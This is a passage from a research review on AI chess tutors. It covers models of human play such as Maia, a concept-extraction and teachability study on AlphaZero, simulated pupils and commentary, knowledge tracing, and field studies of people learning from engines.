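A program recommends the move with the highest Q. If it can help only once in a game, it should do so where the gain is largest. Q and the gain both account for the mistakes people are likely to make, and they cover the rest of the game, not just the next few plies.

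Narayanan and colleagues first tested this on simulated players, using 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. The move chosen for the player's level gave better results than Stockfish's move at every rating, by just over 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 at 2400. So in most positions, it makes little difference which move a player receives.

Detecting such small differences with people could take tens of thousands of games. Narayanan and colleagues therefore selected 100 positions, 20 for each rating, in which the model predicted that its move would gain at least 20 percentage points over both Stockfish's move and a typical human move. They recruited 20 players through local chess clubs, and each played 30 games from positions near their level. Every game began just after the player's side had made one of these three moves. The player then continued against the human-move model,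 with three minutes on the clock and two seconds added per move.

For players rated below 2000, the moves chosen for their level led to significantly better results than Stockfish's. At the lowest level the difference was over 35 percentage points. At the highest level there was no difference, although the model had predicted a gain of at least 20 points there too. Strong players evidently handled Stockfish's moves better than the model predicted, and weak players handled them worse.

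This is good evidence that an engine's best move can be the wrong one to give a club player. The size of the effect applies only to the selected positions, and with 20 positions per rating it may depend heavily on a few of them. The experiment also doesn't show whether a move did well because the player could follow it up or because the opponent, a model of players at the same level, answered it badly. Because the program had already made the move, the study did not test whether people would accept a recommendation that looks less impressive than Stockfish's.

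The best choice also depends on how often the program helps. In simulated games, moves chosen for an 800-rated player remained better than Stockfish's even when the program played as many as half of the player's moves. Moves chosen for a 2400-rated player were better only when the program played up to about 5% of the moves. With more help than that, Stockfish's moves worked better because the program could more often play the follow-up itself. The value network does not account for this future help, but Hamade and colleagues' look-ahead partner does, by averaging over the coin tosses.

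Narayanan and colleagues also looked at which positions the program would choose if it helped on about 5% of moves. For 800-rated players, the enemy king was badly exposed about 19 percentage points more often in these positions than in the others. The difference was much smaller for stronger players. Perhaps beginners get good attacks but need help finishing them, which a coach could work on.

A program could also help as in hand and brain, by narrowing the choice and leaving the decision to the player. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this outside chess with 1,600 people who played a game about containing wildfires. An AI scored the possible actions and let the player choose only among those that scored close enough to the best. An algorithm set the cutoff by trying different values and comparing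 players' results. People with this help scored about 30% higher than people without it, and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone.

That is synergy in the strict sense, but it may not carry over to chess. Straitouri and colleagues designed their method for situations where a person may have information the AI lacks. A chess engine has complete information about the position, so a player choosing among its best moves has much less to add. Narrowing the player's choices could still help them do better than they would alone.

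People can already play hand and brain with Maia on the project's website, as Maia Chess (2024) announced. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied 21 club players, rated from 400 to 2200, who each played a full game with Maia 1500 as their teammate. On every turn the player could choose to be the hand or the brain. Against bots close to the player's rating, the teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Nobody played without Maia for comparison, so these results don't show whether it helped.

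In interviews, some players described a calculation much like the look-ahead partner's. One became the brain to limit the ways Maia could go wrong, and another named pieces with which Maia "couldn't really lose a good piece". Several chose to be the hand when there were too many options, so that Maia would narrow them down.

The players gave Maia low ratings as a teammate, averaging 3 out of 6 for trust and 2.4 for team cohesion. They knew only that their teammate was an AI, and one became convinced that it was making bad moves on purpose. Human-like mistakes seem to be less welcome in a partner than in an opponent. But Maia 1500 predicted moves without regard to who would follow them up, so the study did not test a skill-compatible partner. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would give human players Hamade and colleagues' look-ahead partner as the brain, with a model of the player's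 own level in place of Maia 1100.

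## Testing new concepts and explanations on a simulated learner

A player can follow up a well-chosen move without learning the idea behind it. To teach what a superhuman engine knows, researchers have to find such ideas, including ones no person has named, and pick out those that people can learn. Human trials are slow, and few players are strong enough to judge an idea that is new to chess, so researchers have begun to test concepts and explanations on simulated learners first.

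### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people might not know. The journal PNAS published a version of the study in 2025. A concept in this work is a list of weights, v, applied to the numbers inside the network. To find one, the researchers compared positions from a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with positions from a line it rejected. They then looked for the smallest weights that satisfy

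v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for as many pairs as possible. Here z⁺ holds the network's internal numbers for a position from the preferred line, and z⁻ holds those for one from the rejected line. Keeping the weights small in total sets most of them to zero, so each concept depends on only a few of the numbers.

The method needs no labels from people, so it can find concepts that have no name, but it also gives no description of them. A person can learn a concept only by studying the positions that score highest on it and the moves AlphaZero plays there.

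### Teachability

Many of these lists of weights will mean nothing to a learner. Schut and colleagues filtered them by teachability, which is how much a student improves on new examples of a concept after seeing other examples of it. The student was a version of AlphaZero.

For each concept, the researchers picked a student from the versions of the program saved during training. They used the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in under 20% of the concept's positions, so that the student did not yet apply the concept but was otherwise as strong as possible. They trained the student to copy the finished program's policy on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions.

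The comparison with random positions matters because almost any lesson from a stronger player should help a little. Suppose the student matches the teacher's move in 15% of new positions before training, 40% after studying the concept and 22% after studying random positions. Then only 18 of the 25 percentage points gained can be attributed to studying the concept.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second test checked for novelty by comparing how well each concept could be reproduced from patterns in the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in its activity on human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, those that AlphaZero's games did not reproduce better. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

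### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues then took some of the surviving concepts to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each of these three phases had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, so each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all.

| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase | Gain |
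|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 points |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging, but each was tested on few puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for the first three and 16 for the fourth, who would then have improved by only one puzzle. Together they would have solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 after. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few percent of the time. But the sets were different, and a slightly easier set after the lessons could explain a good part of the gain.

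The study also had no human control group. Some of the machine students trained on random positions and so, in effect, served as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the final test. The four grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or something more general, such as that the answers to these puzzles tend to be quiet moves they would normally dismiss.

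An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who found an equally good move got no credit. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's test on ordinary positions, Stockfish and the strongest version of Leela agreed on only 47% of moves. The grandmasters' positions were different, but a third-phase score of 42% or 58% may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

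The results therefore suggest that grandmasters can learn something from AlphaZero's choices in a short time. They don't show that the teachability filter helped, because the grandmasters saw no concepts that had failed it. Schut and colleagues caution that a machine student may not learn as a person does, so the filter may have kept concepts that don't suit grandmasters and thrown out concepts that people could have learned. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) still calls the filter a promising way to find machine concepts that people can learn.

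### Where human concepts fade

There is some reason for this caution. In a 2025 paper, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They fitted probes to its layers to detect six familiar ideas, including knight outposts and control of the center. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy had usually dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18.

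They also tried the probes on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorized openings useless. Accuracy fell again, by 1 to 12 percentage points depending on the idea and the type of probe, though the paper's summary gives the drop as 10% to 20%. The network's representation of even simple ideas seems to depend partly on the usual arrangement of the pieces.

A low probe score means that an idea is hard to read from a layer, not that the network has stopped using it. The last layers mainly select a move and may no longer need to represent "knight outpost" separately. Even so, a search for concepts in the deeper layers is likely to find many that no person would recognize. An earlier version of AlphaZero is poorly suited to filtering these out, because it has the same kind of layers as its teacher and may learn such concepts easily.

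*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that raising Maia-3's rating setting shifts its computation towards deeper layers, and compared this with evidence that people plan further ahead as they improve. It isn't known whether human concepts also become harder to read in Maia-3's deeper layers.

### A human-move model as the student

An obvious change would be to replace the earlier version of AlphaZero with a model trained to predict human moves. An early AlphaZero is weak because it has not finished learning from its own games, and the gaps in its knowledge may not resemble a club player's. Maia-3 set to 1500 at least makes many of the mistakes that 1500-rated players make.

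The experiment would need two copies of the model at the same rating. A developer would train one copy on positions from the concept, with the superhuman engine's moves as the answers, and the other on an equal number of random positions with the same kind of answers. On new positions from the concept, teachability at rating r would be

T(r) = A_concept(r) − A_random(r)

where A is the average probability that each copy gives to the engine's move. Suppose that at 1500 the copy trained on the concept reaches 35% and the other copy 14%, while at 1100 they reach 9% and 7%. The concept's teachability is 21 points at 1500 and 2 points at 1100, so a tutor would save it for the stronger pupil. An earlier AlphaZero cannot give this kind of answer, because its stages of training don't correspond to human ratings.

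Comparing expected losses would be even better than comparing matches with the engine, because it would give credit for any good move. The developer should also check that the trained copy still predicts people's moves in unrelated positions. If it doesn't, it has become a slightly stronger engine and no longer simulates a person.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have used a human-move model to filter new concepts. Inamdar and colleagues came close by training copies of Maia-2 as learners, but they used existing puzzles and were studying which order of practice worked best.

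One of the proposal's weaknesses is that fine-tuning is not much like human learning. A network adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch, often over thousands of examples, while a person may grasp an idea from three positions and a sentence of explanation, then forget it within days. Of two concepts, the one that is easier for the network to learn could therefore be harder for a person.

Maia-2 may also start with too much chess knowledge, since at low skill settings it still represents the threats that it ignores. Jiao and colleagues retrained only its last layer, and the share of its moves that ignored the relevant concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1%, in positions and at settings where it had originally gone wrong. A new concept could likewise look easy to learn because the model already represents it. Fitting a probe for the concept before any training would help detect this. If the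 concept is already there, a quick improvement is little evidence of how a person would fare.

Siu and Istead found that UniMaia generally predicts higher-rated players more accurately, because they are more consistent. But the networks lack the calculation needed to simulate very strong players. Carlson got better results by adding Stockfish's evaluations to Maia-3's predictions, which suggests that Maia-3 alone misses a good deal of what elite players work out at the board. A grandmaster might accept a strange idea after checking a few lines, which a simulated student that never looks ahead can't do.

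The proposal would be easy to test on people. A researcher could teach club players some concepts that the model rates as teachable at their level and some that it rates as unteachable, using the same number of examples for each, and see whether the players learn more of the concepts rated teachable.

### Deciding what to explain

Maia can learn only from positions and moves, whereas teachers also use words, which can make a large difference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which people could not reliably infer a concept from examples but could apply a written definition that a program had learned. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had to work from examples. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a language model could teach a superhuman chess concept in conversation, making up quizzes to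 find gaps in the person's understanding. In the final test, the person would judge how far the concept applied to a new position.

A teacher with limited time has to decide what to explain. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, had one language model make this decision for a weaker one, and later work builds on the idea. The teacher saw a few examples of how the student answered with and without help. For each new question x, it then estimated the student's confidence in the right answer in both cases and calculated

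U(x) = c_with(x) − c_without(x)

The teacher explained the questions with the largest U, meaning those where an explanation would most raise the student's confidence. If an explanation would raise that confidence from 30% to 80% on one question and from 10% to 15% on another, the teacher should explain the first, although the second is harder. A chess tutor follows the same reasoning when it chooses to explain the poisoned pawn rather than the deep sacrifice.

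The main tests used yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The student alone was right 58% of the time. When the teacher explained the 20% of questions with the highest predicted gain, accuracy rose by up to 7 percentage points. Explaining 40% raised it to 71%, but when the teacher explained every question, accuracy was only 63%, because some explanations were wrong and led the student to miss questions it would have got right alone.

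A better model of the student would have helped more. When the student reported its actual confidence to the teacher, accuracy reached 76% with only 20% of the questions explained. The gain from explaining 20% of the questions shrank to about 2 points when the teacher had to rely on its own answers instead of the correct ones. A chess tutor has an advantage here because a superhuman engine supplies answers that are almost always right.

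In Saha and colleagues' study, tailoring explanations to the student helped less than predicting when the student needed help. To tailor them, the researchers showed the teacher explanations that had corrected that student's mistakes and asked for more like them. This added about 2 points, and the effect was not statistically significant in a test with larger models.

They also tested whether the student improved on questions that nobody had explained, which is closer to what a teacher wants. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6% after studying ten explained examples. Examples with answers but no explanations raised it to 59%, so the explanations contributed less than half of the improvement.

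Later work, also with machines as students, supports the general idea. In *Teaching the Harness* (2026), a teacher model first profiled its student, then taught it procedures for carrying out tasks. This teacher did better than one without a profile in all four main runs, and the procedures kept helping after the teacher was removed.

An explanation that helps immediately may teach nothing lasting. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared two ways of scoring explanations of a model's answers. In one, a judge read the explanation and tried to predict the answer. In the other, a student model trained on explanations and then had to predict answers. For one family of explanations, which listed the most influential parts of the input in a fixed template, the two scores were only weakly related or moved in opposite directions. Similarly, a chess tutor that picks explanations by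 whether a simulated pupil finds the move at once could pick ones that don't help the pupil in later positions.

### A simulated chess pupil that reads advice

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built what seems to be the first trained simulation of individual chess pupils that responds to written advice. They began by training a small language model on 100,000 records from 100 Lichess players. They then made a separate version for each of 30 other players, using 1,000 records per player. Some records contained only a position and the player's move. The rest also contained a mistake, advice about it and the engine's move.

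The simulated learner was tested on two abilities. Fidelity is how often it predicts the player's actual move. Responsiveness is how often it switches from the player's mistake to the engine's move after reading the advice.

| Simulated pupil | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 72% |
| StudentSim | 51% | 91% |

Maia-2 can't take advice as input, so its 27% is only how often it would have chosen the engine's move anyway. OpenAI's general-purpose models responded well to the advice but played unlike the people they were imitating. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) likewise warns that a language model told to act as a student mostly reverts to its usual behavior. StudentSim did well on both measures. Its 6-point lead over Maia-2 in fidelity is less impressive than it looks because the comparison left out Maia-3, which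 has beaten Maia-2 by nearly as much on other tests.

In one example, a player with a queen, bishop and pawn against a bare king pushed the pawn and missed a strong queen check. The advice, phrased as a question, was that it might be better to cut off the king first with a check from the queenside. It didn't name the square. Maia-2 repeated the pawn push, GPT-5.4 moved the queen to the wrong square, and StudentSim found the check.

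A good simulated pupil probably shouldn't score 91% for responsiveness, because real pupils misread hints, or understand them and still choose the wrong square. None of the 30 players received the advice, which a language model wrote afterwards, and the "corrected" move was always the engine's. The score therefore measures how well the simulation follows hints, and nobody knows how often these players would have followed them. A tutor can't learn which explanations are confusing from a pupil that nearly always understands.

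Yang and colleagues then used the simulation to train a chess tutor. The tutor wrote advice about a real player's mistake, the simulated pupil chose a new move, and the tutor earned a reward if the new move was better. Eight competitive players rated advice from this tutor and two others without knowing which tutor had written it.

| Tutor | Answers with no misleading error | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalization (1 to 5) |
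|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor scored highest in every column, but the simulated pupil may not account for most of its lead. The tutor's reward also penalized false statements about the board and favored the intended teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 version's did not. These two additions correspond closely to the two columns with the largest gains. In the guidance column, which depends more on the pupil's response, the lead over the GPT-5.4 version is only 0.23 on a five-point scale. The simulated pupil used for the reward was a general model trained on all 100 players, not a model of any one person. The raters judged the advice by reading it, so the study does not show whether it improved anyone's play.

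A further risk of training a tutor on a simulated student is that errors in the simulation pass into the tutor's reward, as *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* points out. A partial check is to test the tutor on simulated students that were not used in its training. *PEARL* (2026) did this with a tutor that teaches by asking questions. The tutor's score rose from 82.3 to 93.3 with one new student and from 78.6 to 93.5 with another, so it had not merely learned the quirks of the student used in training. But all of these students were language models and may share quirks that people lack.

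### Commentary and the reader's level

Programs can now write fluent chess commentary, and some also play very well. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) connects one of Leela's networks to a small language model. The combined model explains its own moves and plays at an estimated Lichess blitz rating of 2697, close to a typical grandmaster's. The paper tests the explanations through the model's playing strength, its success on puzzles and scores from another language model. None of these tests measures whether a 1200-rated reader can use the explanations.

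One system, described in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), does take the player's level into account. It receives the player's rating, earlier moves and remaining time, then explains the purpose of a move. A language model graded the commentary for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The same grading served as the reward during training, so high grades partly reflect that the system was trained to score well on it.

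A stricter test is whether the idea in an explanation also applies to new positions. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, gave language models four positions that follow from a good move and four that follow from a worse one. The models had to write a short program that checks for a feature separating the two groups. Press and Golubev then ran the program on 24 unseen positions, including some of a third type, which resemble the good ones except that a later mistake has lost the advantage. The score is the program's accuracy on the type it classified least accurately.

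When asked directly, eight models averaged 3% to 17%. They tended to pick out incidental features of the position, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which was still true after the advantage had gone. Press and Golubev's method first builds a list of features that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then selects those that fit the move in question. It raised the scores to between 17% and 30%. Fifteen titled players preferred its explanations to the direct ones 59.9% of the time, although the margin of error (48.5% to 70.9%) includes an even split. On questions where all the players who answered agreed, the figure was 74.6%, with a wider margin of error.

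Like teachability, this score depends on new examples, but it doesn't involve a learner. A feature can hold in every new position and still be too complicated for a club player to notice.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested explanations on readers. They had OpenAI's language model o3 describe Stockfish's plan for a puzzle, which included answers to several possible replies. A player then tried the puzzle using the description. At each turn, the program considered the opponent's three best replies and continued with the one the player handled worst. The player's score was the chance of winning at the end, and perfect play would have scored 72.2%.

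Thirty university students took part, and 25 of them reported a Chess.com rating. They played some puzzles without help, some with a description from a chess book and some with the one o3 wrote. The table also shows o3's results when it took the students' place.

| Reader | No description | From the book | Written by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 800 or below | 39.6% | 49.4% | 45.3% |
| Rated 801 to 1300 | 45.7% | 55.8% | 55.0% |
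| Rated 1301 to 2000 | 55.3% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| All students | 43.7% | 53.1% | 51.3% |
| o3 | 38.7% | 58.8% | 61.9% |

Both descriptions helped at every level. The students did slightly better with the book's description and o3 did better with its own, so a developer who used o3 as the simulated reader would have picked the wrong one. But the students' difference was small, and it reversed when the opponent always played the engine's first choice, with students scoring 60.4% with o3's text and 57.3% with the book's. Apparently, o3's text conveyed the main line well but prepared people less well for other replies. Cui and colleagues conclude that language models are not reliable substitutes for human readers.

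The middle group gained most from o3's text, at 9 percentage points, compared with 6 for the weakest players and 3 for the strongest. With 25 people in three groups, that pattern could easily be chance. Everyone read the same o3 text while solving a given puzzle, so the experiment didn't measure how much adapting the text to the reader helps, or what the students could do later without it. To test both directly, researchers could have o3 write one version for readers rated 800 and another for readers rated 1600, give each group both kinds, and then set new puzzles with no text.

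## Does the model of the student matter as much as the model of the game?

A student model could help a learner play well with a program's help, help the program choose better lessons, or help the learner play better alone later. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The evidence is fairly clear for assisted play. Partners built around Maia did better in team games than Leela, although they were weaker at ordinary chess, and people rated below 2000 did better after moves chosen for their level than after Stockfish's moves.

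But good assisted play can hide poor learning. In the 12-week trial with chess clubs, participants who could press a button to see the best move played significantly better in their training games, INSEAD Knowledge reports. The others gradually caught up without the button, and improved about twice as much in tests without assistance. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a participant playing the board game Othello asked an AI assistant where to play, then asked only "now?" four times in a row. This person rated their success at 6 out of 7 with the assistant and 1 out of 7 in the final round without it.

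The model of the game matters more if we compare what a chess tutor would lose without each model. Without the engine, the tutor would start to teach bad moves. Without the student model, it would resemble a chess book with an engine attached, and people do learn from those. But a developer with a working tutor would probably gain more by improving the student model. Stockfish is already far stronger than any person, and another 100 rating points would change hardly any of its advice to a 1500-rated player. The best human-move model still fails to predict about 43% of moves, and part of that error is avoidable.

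### Two views of what a learner needs

Ashton Anderson, one of Maia's developers, argues for a student model in the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*. Anderson says ordinary engines list every imperfect move but "can't separate out what you should work on". Maia can pick out the repeated mistakes typical of a player's level.

Using a model of the student to choose which mistakes to study helps more when the student has little time. Suppose a player makes 30 mistakes in a week, and 10 of them are habitual mistakes that the player could learn to avoid. If the player has time to study only three, a random selection would include an average of one of those 10, while a perfect selection would include three. A player with time to study all 30 would gain only a better order in which to study them.

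The opposing view is that players improve mainly through correct feedback and motivated practice. A player who faces opponents of equal strength already meets positions of suitable difficulty, and an engine can check those games and list the player's mistakes. Lichess also rates its puzzles, so a site can match them to a player using only the player's rating. These are crude student models, but they require almost no resources, so experiments need to test how much a detailed model adds to them.

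Data on ordinary players fit this view but can't establish it. *New Study Reveals How To Best Improve On Chess.com* (TarjeiJS) describes an analysis by Stanford students of 96,000 established users over seven months that associated persistent practice with significant rating gains. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* (Schut, Russek and colleagues, 2025) links faster learning to thinking time and more varied experience. In both cases the players chose how to practice, and people who are improving may enjoy practicing more.

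Feedback on its own may do less than this view suggests. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examined 3,000 Lichess players who had played at least one game against a bot. The number of bot games they had analyzed with an engine was not clearly related to how accurately they played against people. The number of losses they had analyzed had a small, barely significant relation to accuracy in one statistical model and none in another. Lichess doesn't reveal who requested the analysis of a game between two people, so the count probably leaves out most of the analysis these players did.

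### What players do and how they learn

There is a gap between every human-move model in this field and the job of a teacher. Maia-3 estimates

P(move | position, rating)

which describes what players at each rating do. To choose a lesson, a tutor needs to know how a lesson would change one player:

P(move afterwards | position, player, lesson)

Differences between 1500-rated and 1700-rated players don't necessarily show how a player improves from 1500 to 1700, because the two groups are different people. Many of today's 1700-rated players may never have had the weaknesses that keep others at 1500. A move that 1700-rated players find and 1500-rated players miss may therefore not be the next thing for a 1500-rated player to learn.

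An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose every player is either a tactician, who finds a certain combination 90% of the time, or a strategist, who finds it 10% of the time, and nobody ever switches. At a rating of 1500 the two kinds are equally common, so 50% of players find the combination. Tacticians climb more easily and make up 80% of players at 1700, so 74% find it there. An accurate human-move model would show the success rate rising by 24 percentage points between the two levels, although no player has learned the combination.

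Real players do learn, so both learning and this kind of sorting play a part, in proportions nobody has measured. Even when individuals do change, the model doesn't identify which lesson would change them. In the earlier poisoned-pawn example, 1900-rated players might avoid the pawn because they look further ahead in every position. If so, a lesson on trapped queens would help weaker players in that one position but wouldn't teach them to look further ahead.

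Personal models don't predict how a lesson will change someone's play. Maia4All adjusts its embedding to the way a person has been playing, which describes that person better now but doesn't predict how they will play after ten puzzles about forks. The Lichess database could help somewhat, because it contains years of games from the same accounts, and researchers could train a model on how individuals change. But it doesn't record what those players studied in between. To learn the effect of a lesson, researchers have to give it to some learners and not to others.

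### Knowledge tracing

Designers of tutoring software have modeled learning directly for decades. Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the best-known method, knowledge tracing, in the 1990s. It treats a subject as a set of skills, each of which a learner either knows or doesn't know. The program can't observe this directly, so it estimates the probability that the learner knows each skill and updates the estimate after every answer.

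The update uses three other numbers. The slip rate, s, is the chance that someone who knows the skill answers wrongly. The guess rate, g, is the chance that someone who doesn't know it answers correctly. The learning rate, t, is the chance that someone who doesn't know the skill learns it from one practice problem.

Take a learner who has a 40% chance of knowing how to spot a knight fork, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. The learner solves a fork puzzle. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the learner already knew the skill is

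p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The program then allows for learning from the puzzle itself. With a learning rate of 0.1, a tenth of the remaining 25% moves across:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.08, and learning would have brought it back up to 0.17.

The jump from 0.4 to 0.75 reflects new information about the learner, who has not changed. Only the small step to 0.775 represents learning. Fine-tuning a personal chess model resembles the first step, since it refines an estimate of how someone plays, but human-move models have no step that represents learning.

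The second step is the one that matters for choosing a lesson. The expected gain from one practice problem is (1 − p)t, the chance that the learner lacks the skill times the chance of acquiring it. Here are invented values for the three positions in the earlier lesson example:

| Skill needed | Chance the learner has it (p) | Learning rate (t) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sacrifice | 2% | 1% | 1.0 point |
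| Simple recapture | 97% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Poisoned pawn | 20% | 10% | 8.0 |

The poisoned pawn is again the best choice, but for a different reason. A human-move model can help estimate p but not t, and the rule of comparing 1500-rated with 1900-rated players in effect used the difference between the two groups as a stand-in for t. If t for the poisoned pawn were 1%, its expected gain would be 0.8 points, the lowest of the three, although the model's predictions at every rating would be the same.

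Knowledge tracing has serious weaknesses of its own. Someone has to divide chess into skills and label each position by the skills it requires, and a single move may need several. Each skill is treated as either present or absent, so the model cannot represent a player who sees forks on an open board but misses them in a crowded one. The basic version assumes pupils never forget a skill. It also uses one learning rate per skill regardless of the type of lesson, so it can help decide when a pupil should move on to another skill but not whether a puzzle or an explanation would teach the current one better.

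The two methods could be combined by having a human-move model adjust the guess rate and slip rate to each position. Fixed rates make little sense for chess, because a fork is harder to find in a crowded middlegame than in a bare endgame. A tutor might use the success rate of 1100-rated players as the guess rate and the failure rate of 2000-rated players as the slip rate. This would be a crude approximation, since some players rated 1100 do know the skill. The learning rates would still have to be estimated from people who had taken the lessons.

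### People who trained with engines

The longest record of people learning from chess programs goes back to the 1970s. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Chess computers spread through Western countries after 1977, but a shortage of microchips kept them out of the Soviet Union (INSEAD Knowledge, *Mastering the Game*). The study therefore compares players who gained access at different times. Those with access improved, with an estimated gain of roughly 11 rating points a year. This comparison relies on the assumption that nothing else changed differently in the two groups of countries, which the end of the Cold War makes less plausible.

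These machines had no model of the person using them beyond the level the owner selected, so practice against a competent program evidently has some value by itself. ERIM's *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, an early abstract, attributes the improvement to players with access to "sufficiently strong" computers. That is the best available sign that the model of the game mattered to learners when programs could still be too weak.

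One finding in the same study favors the student model. People who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes. A human-like opponent might have taught them this, but Gaessler and Piezunka had no such opponent to compare, so any estimate of the benefit is a guess.

Professional Go players offer a second natural experiment, because superhuman programs reached them suddenly. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to analyze more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of human decisions had stayed roughly level for 66 years, according to Scientific American, and began to climb after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and further opponents in 2017. Players also started introducing new moves earlier in the game. *How Does Artificial Intelligence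 Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 749,190 professional moves from around the time a superhuman program became publicly available. Moves improved most early in the game and came closer to the program's suggestions.

Part of this may be memorization. Professionals can memorize an engine's opening moves, and the researchers scored moves with an engine, so copied openings would raise the scores without deeper understanding. Copying is easiest in the early game. In chess the pattern is more gradual. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci analyzed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and found that play improved markedly when personal computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s, and again when chess engines adopted neural networks. No group of elite players went without these tools, so other causes are hard to rule out.

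The world's best Go players apparently learned a great deal from programs that had no information about them, which is still strong evidence against the view that a student model is essential. But professionals understand their own thinking well enough to serve as their own student model. Unlike beginners, they know which of their judgments the engine has just contradicted, can test an alternative in a few seconds, and often have colleagues to discuss it with.

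Novices seem to be poor at directing their own study. *Monitoring accuracy and self-regulation when learning to play a chess endgame* (2005) describes an experiment in which novices studied an endgame and selected moves to study again. Some could select any number of moves, while others had to select at least two per exercise. During the learning phase, the novices who had to select moves did better than those with a free choice, even though this modest intervention used no model of the learner.

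Of these studies, only the chess-club trial by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani assigned chess training at random over several months. Its groups had the same models of the student and the game, and differed only in the button that revealed the best move, which cut the improvement by more than half. When and how a tutor gives help may therefore matter at least as much as either model.

Participants in that trial were also unusually motivated. Glessmer notes that they could earn bonuses of up to 150 dollars, and *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a leaderboard that ranked them. Even so, those with the button relied on it more and more. When the researchers asked them which kind of training they would prefer in future, the most popular answer, at 40%, was training with no tips.

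### Trials that varied the choice of problems

Researchers have tested lesson selection in other subjects for more than half a century. The best trial for this question varied only how practice problems were selected. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the chess-club trial, taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei for five months. All students had the same videos and the same chatbot tutor. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and a program chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

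The program's student model is similar to knowledge tracing but more detailed. It describes a student with three numbers: the starting level in a module, the highest level the student could reach, and the speed of learning. Ordinary knowledge tracing would have failed because students rarely solved a programming problem on the first attempt, which it would have treated as evidence that nobody was learning. Chung and colleagues instead used a language model to assess how many serious attempts a student had made and whether the student's questions to the chatbot showed an effort to understand. The program kept a set of plausible descriptions of each student, gave more weight to those that fit the latest evidence, and simulated many possible sequences of problems to find the best one.

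The students then took a handwritten exam with no devices. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with the fixed order scored about 32 out of 100, and those with the adaptive order scored 3.6 points more. Adjusted for the students' backgrounds, the difference was 0.15 standard deviations (95% CI: about 0.02 to 0.28). The main analysis left out final-year students because the adaptive program started late for them. Including them lowers the estimate to 0.11, which is not significant by the usual standard.

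Chung and colleagues convert 0.15 standard deviations into six to nine months of schooling, which is hard to believe for a course that lasted five months. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The 3.6-point gain is easier to interpret. It is useful for a change that required no extra teaching, but small compared with the effect of the button in the chess-club trial.

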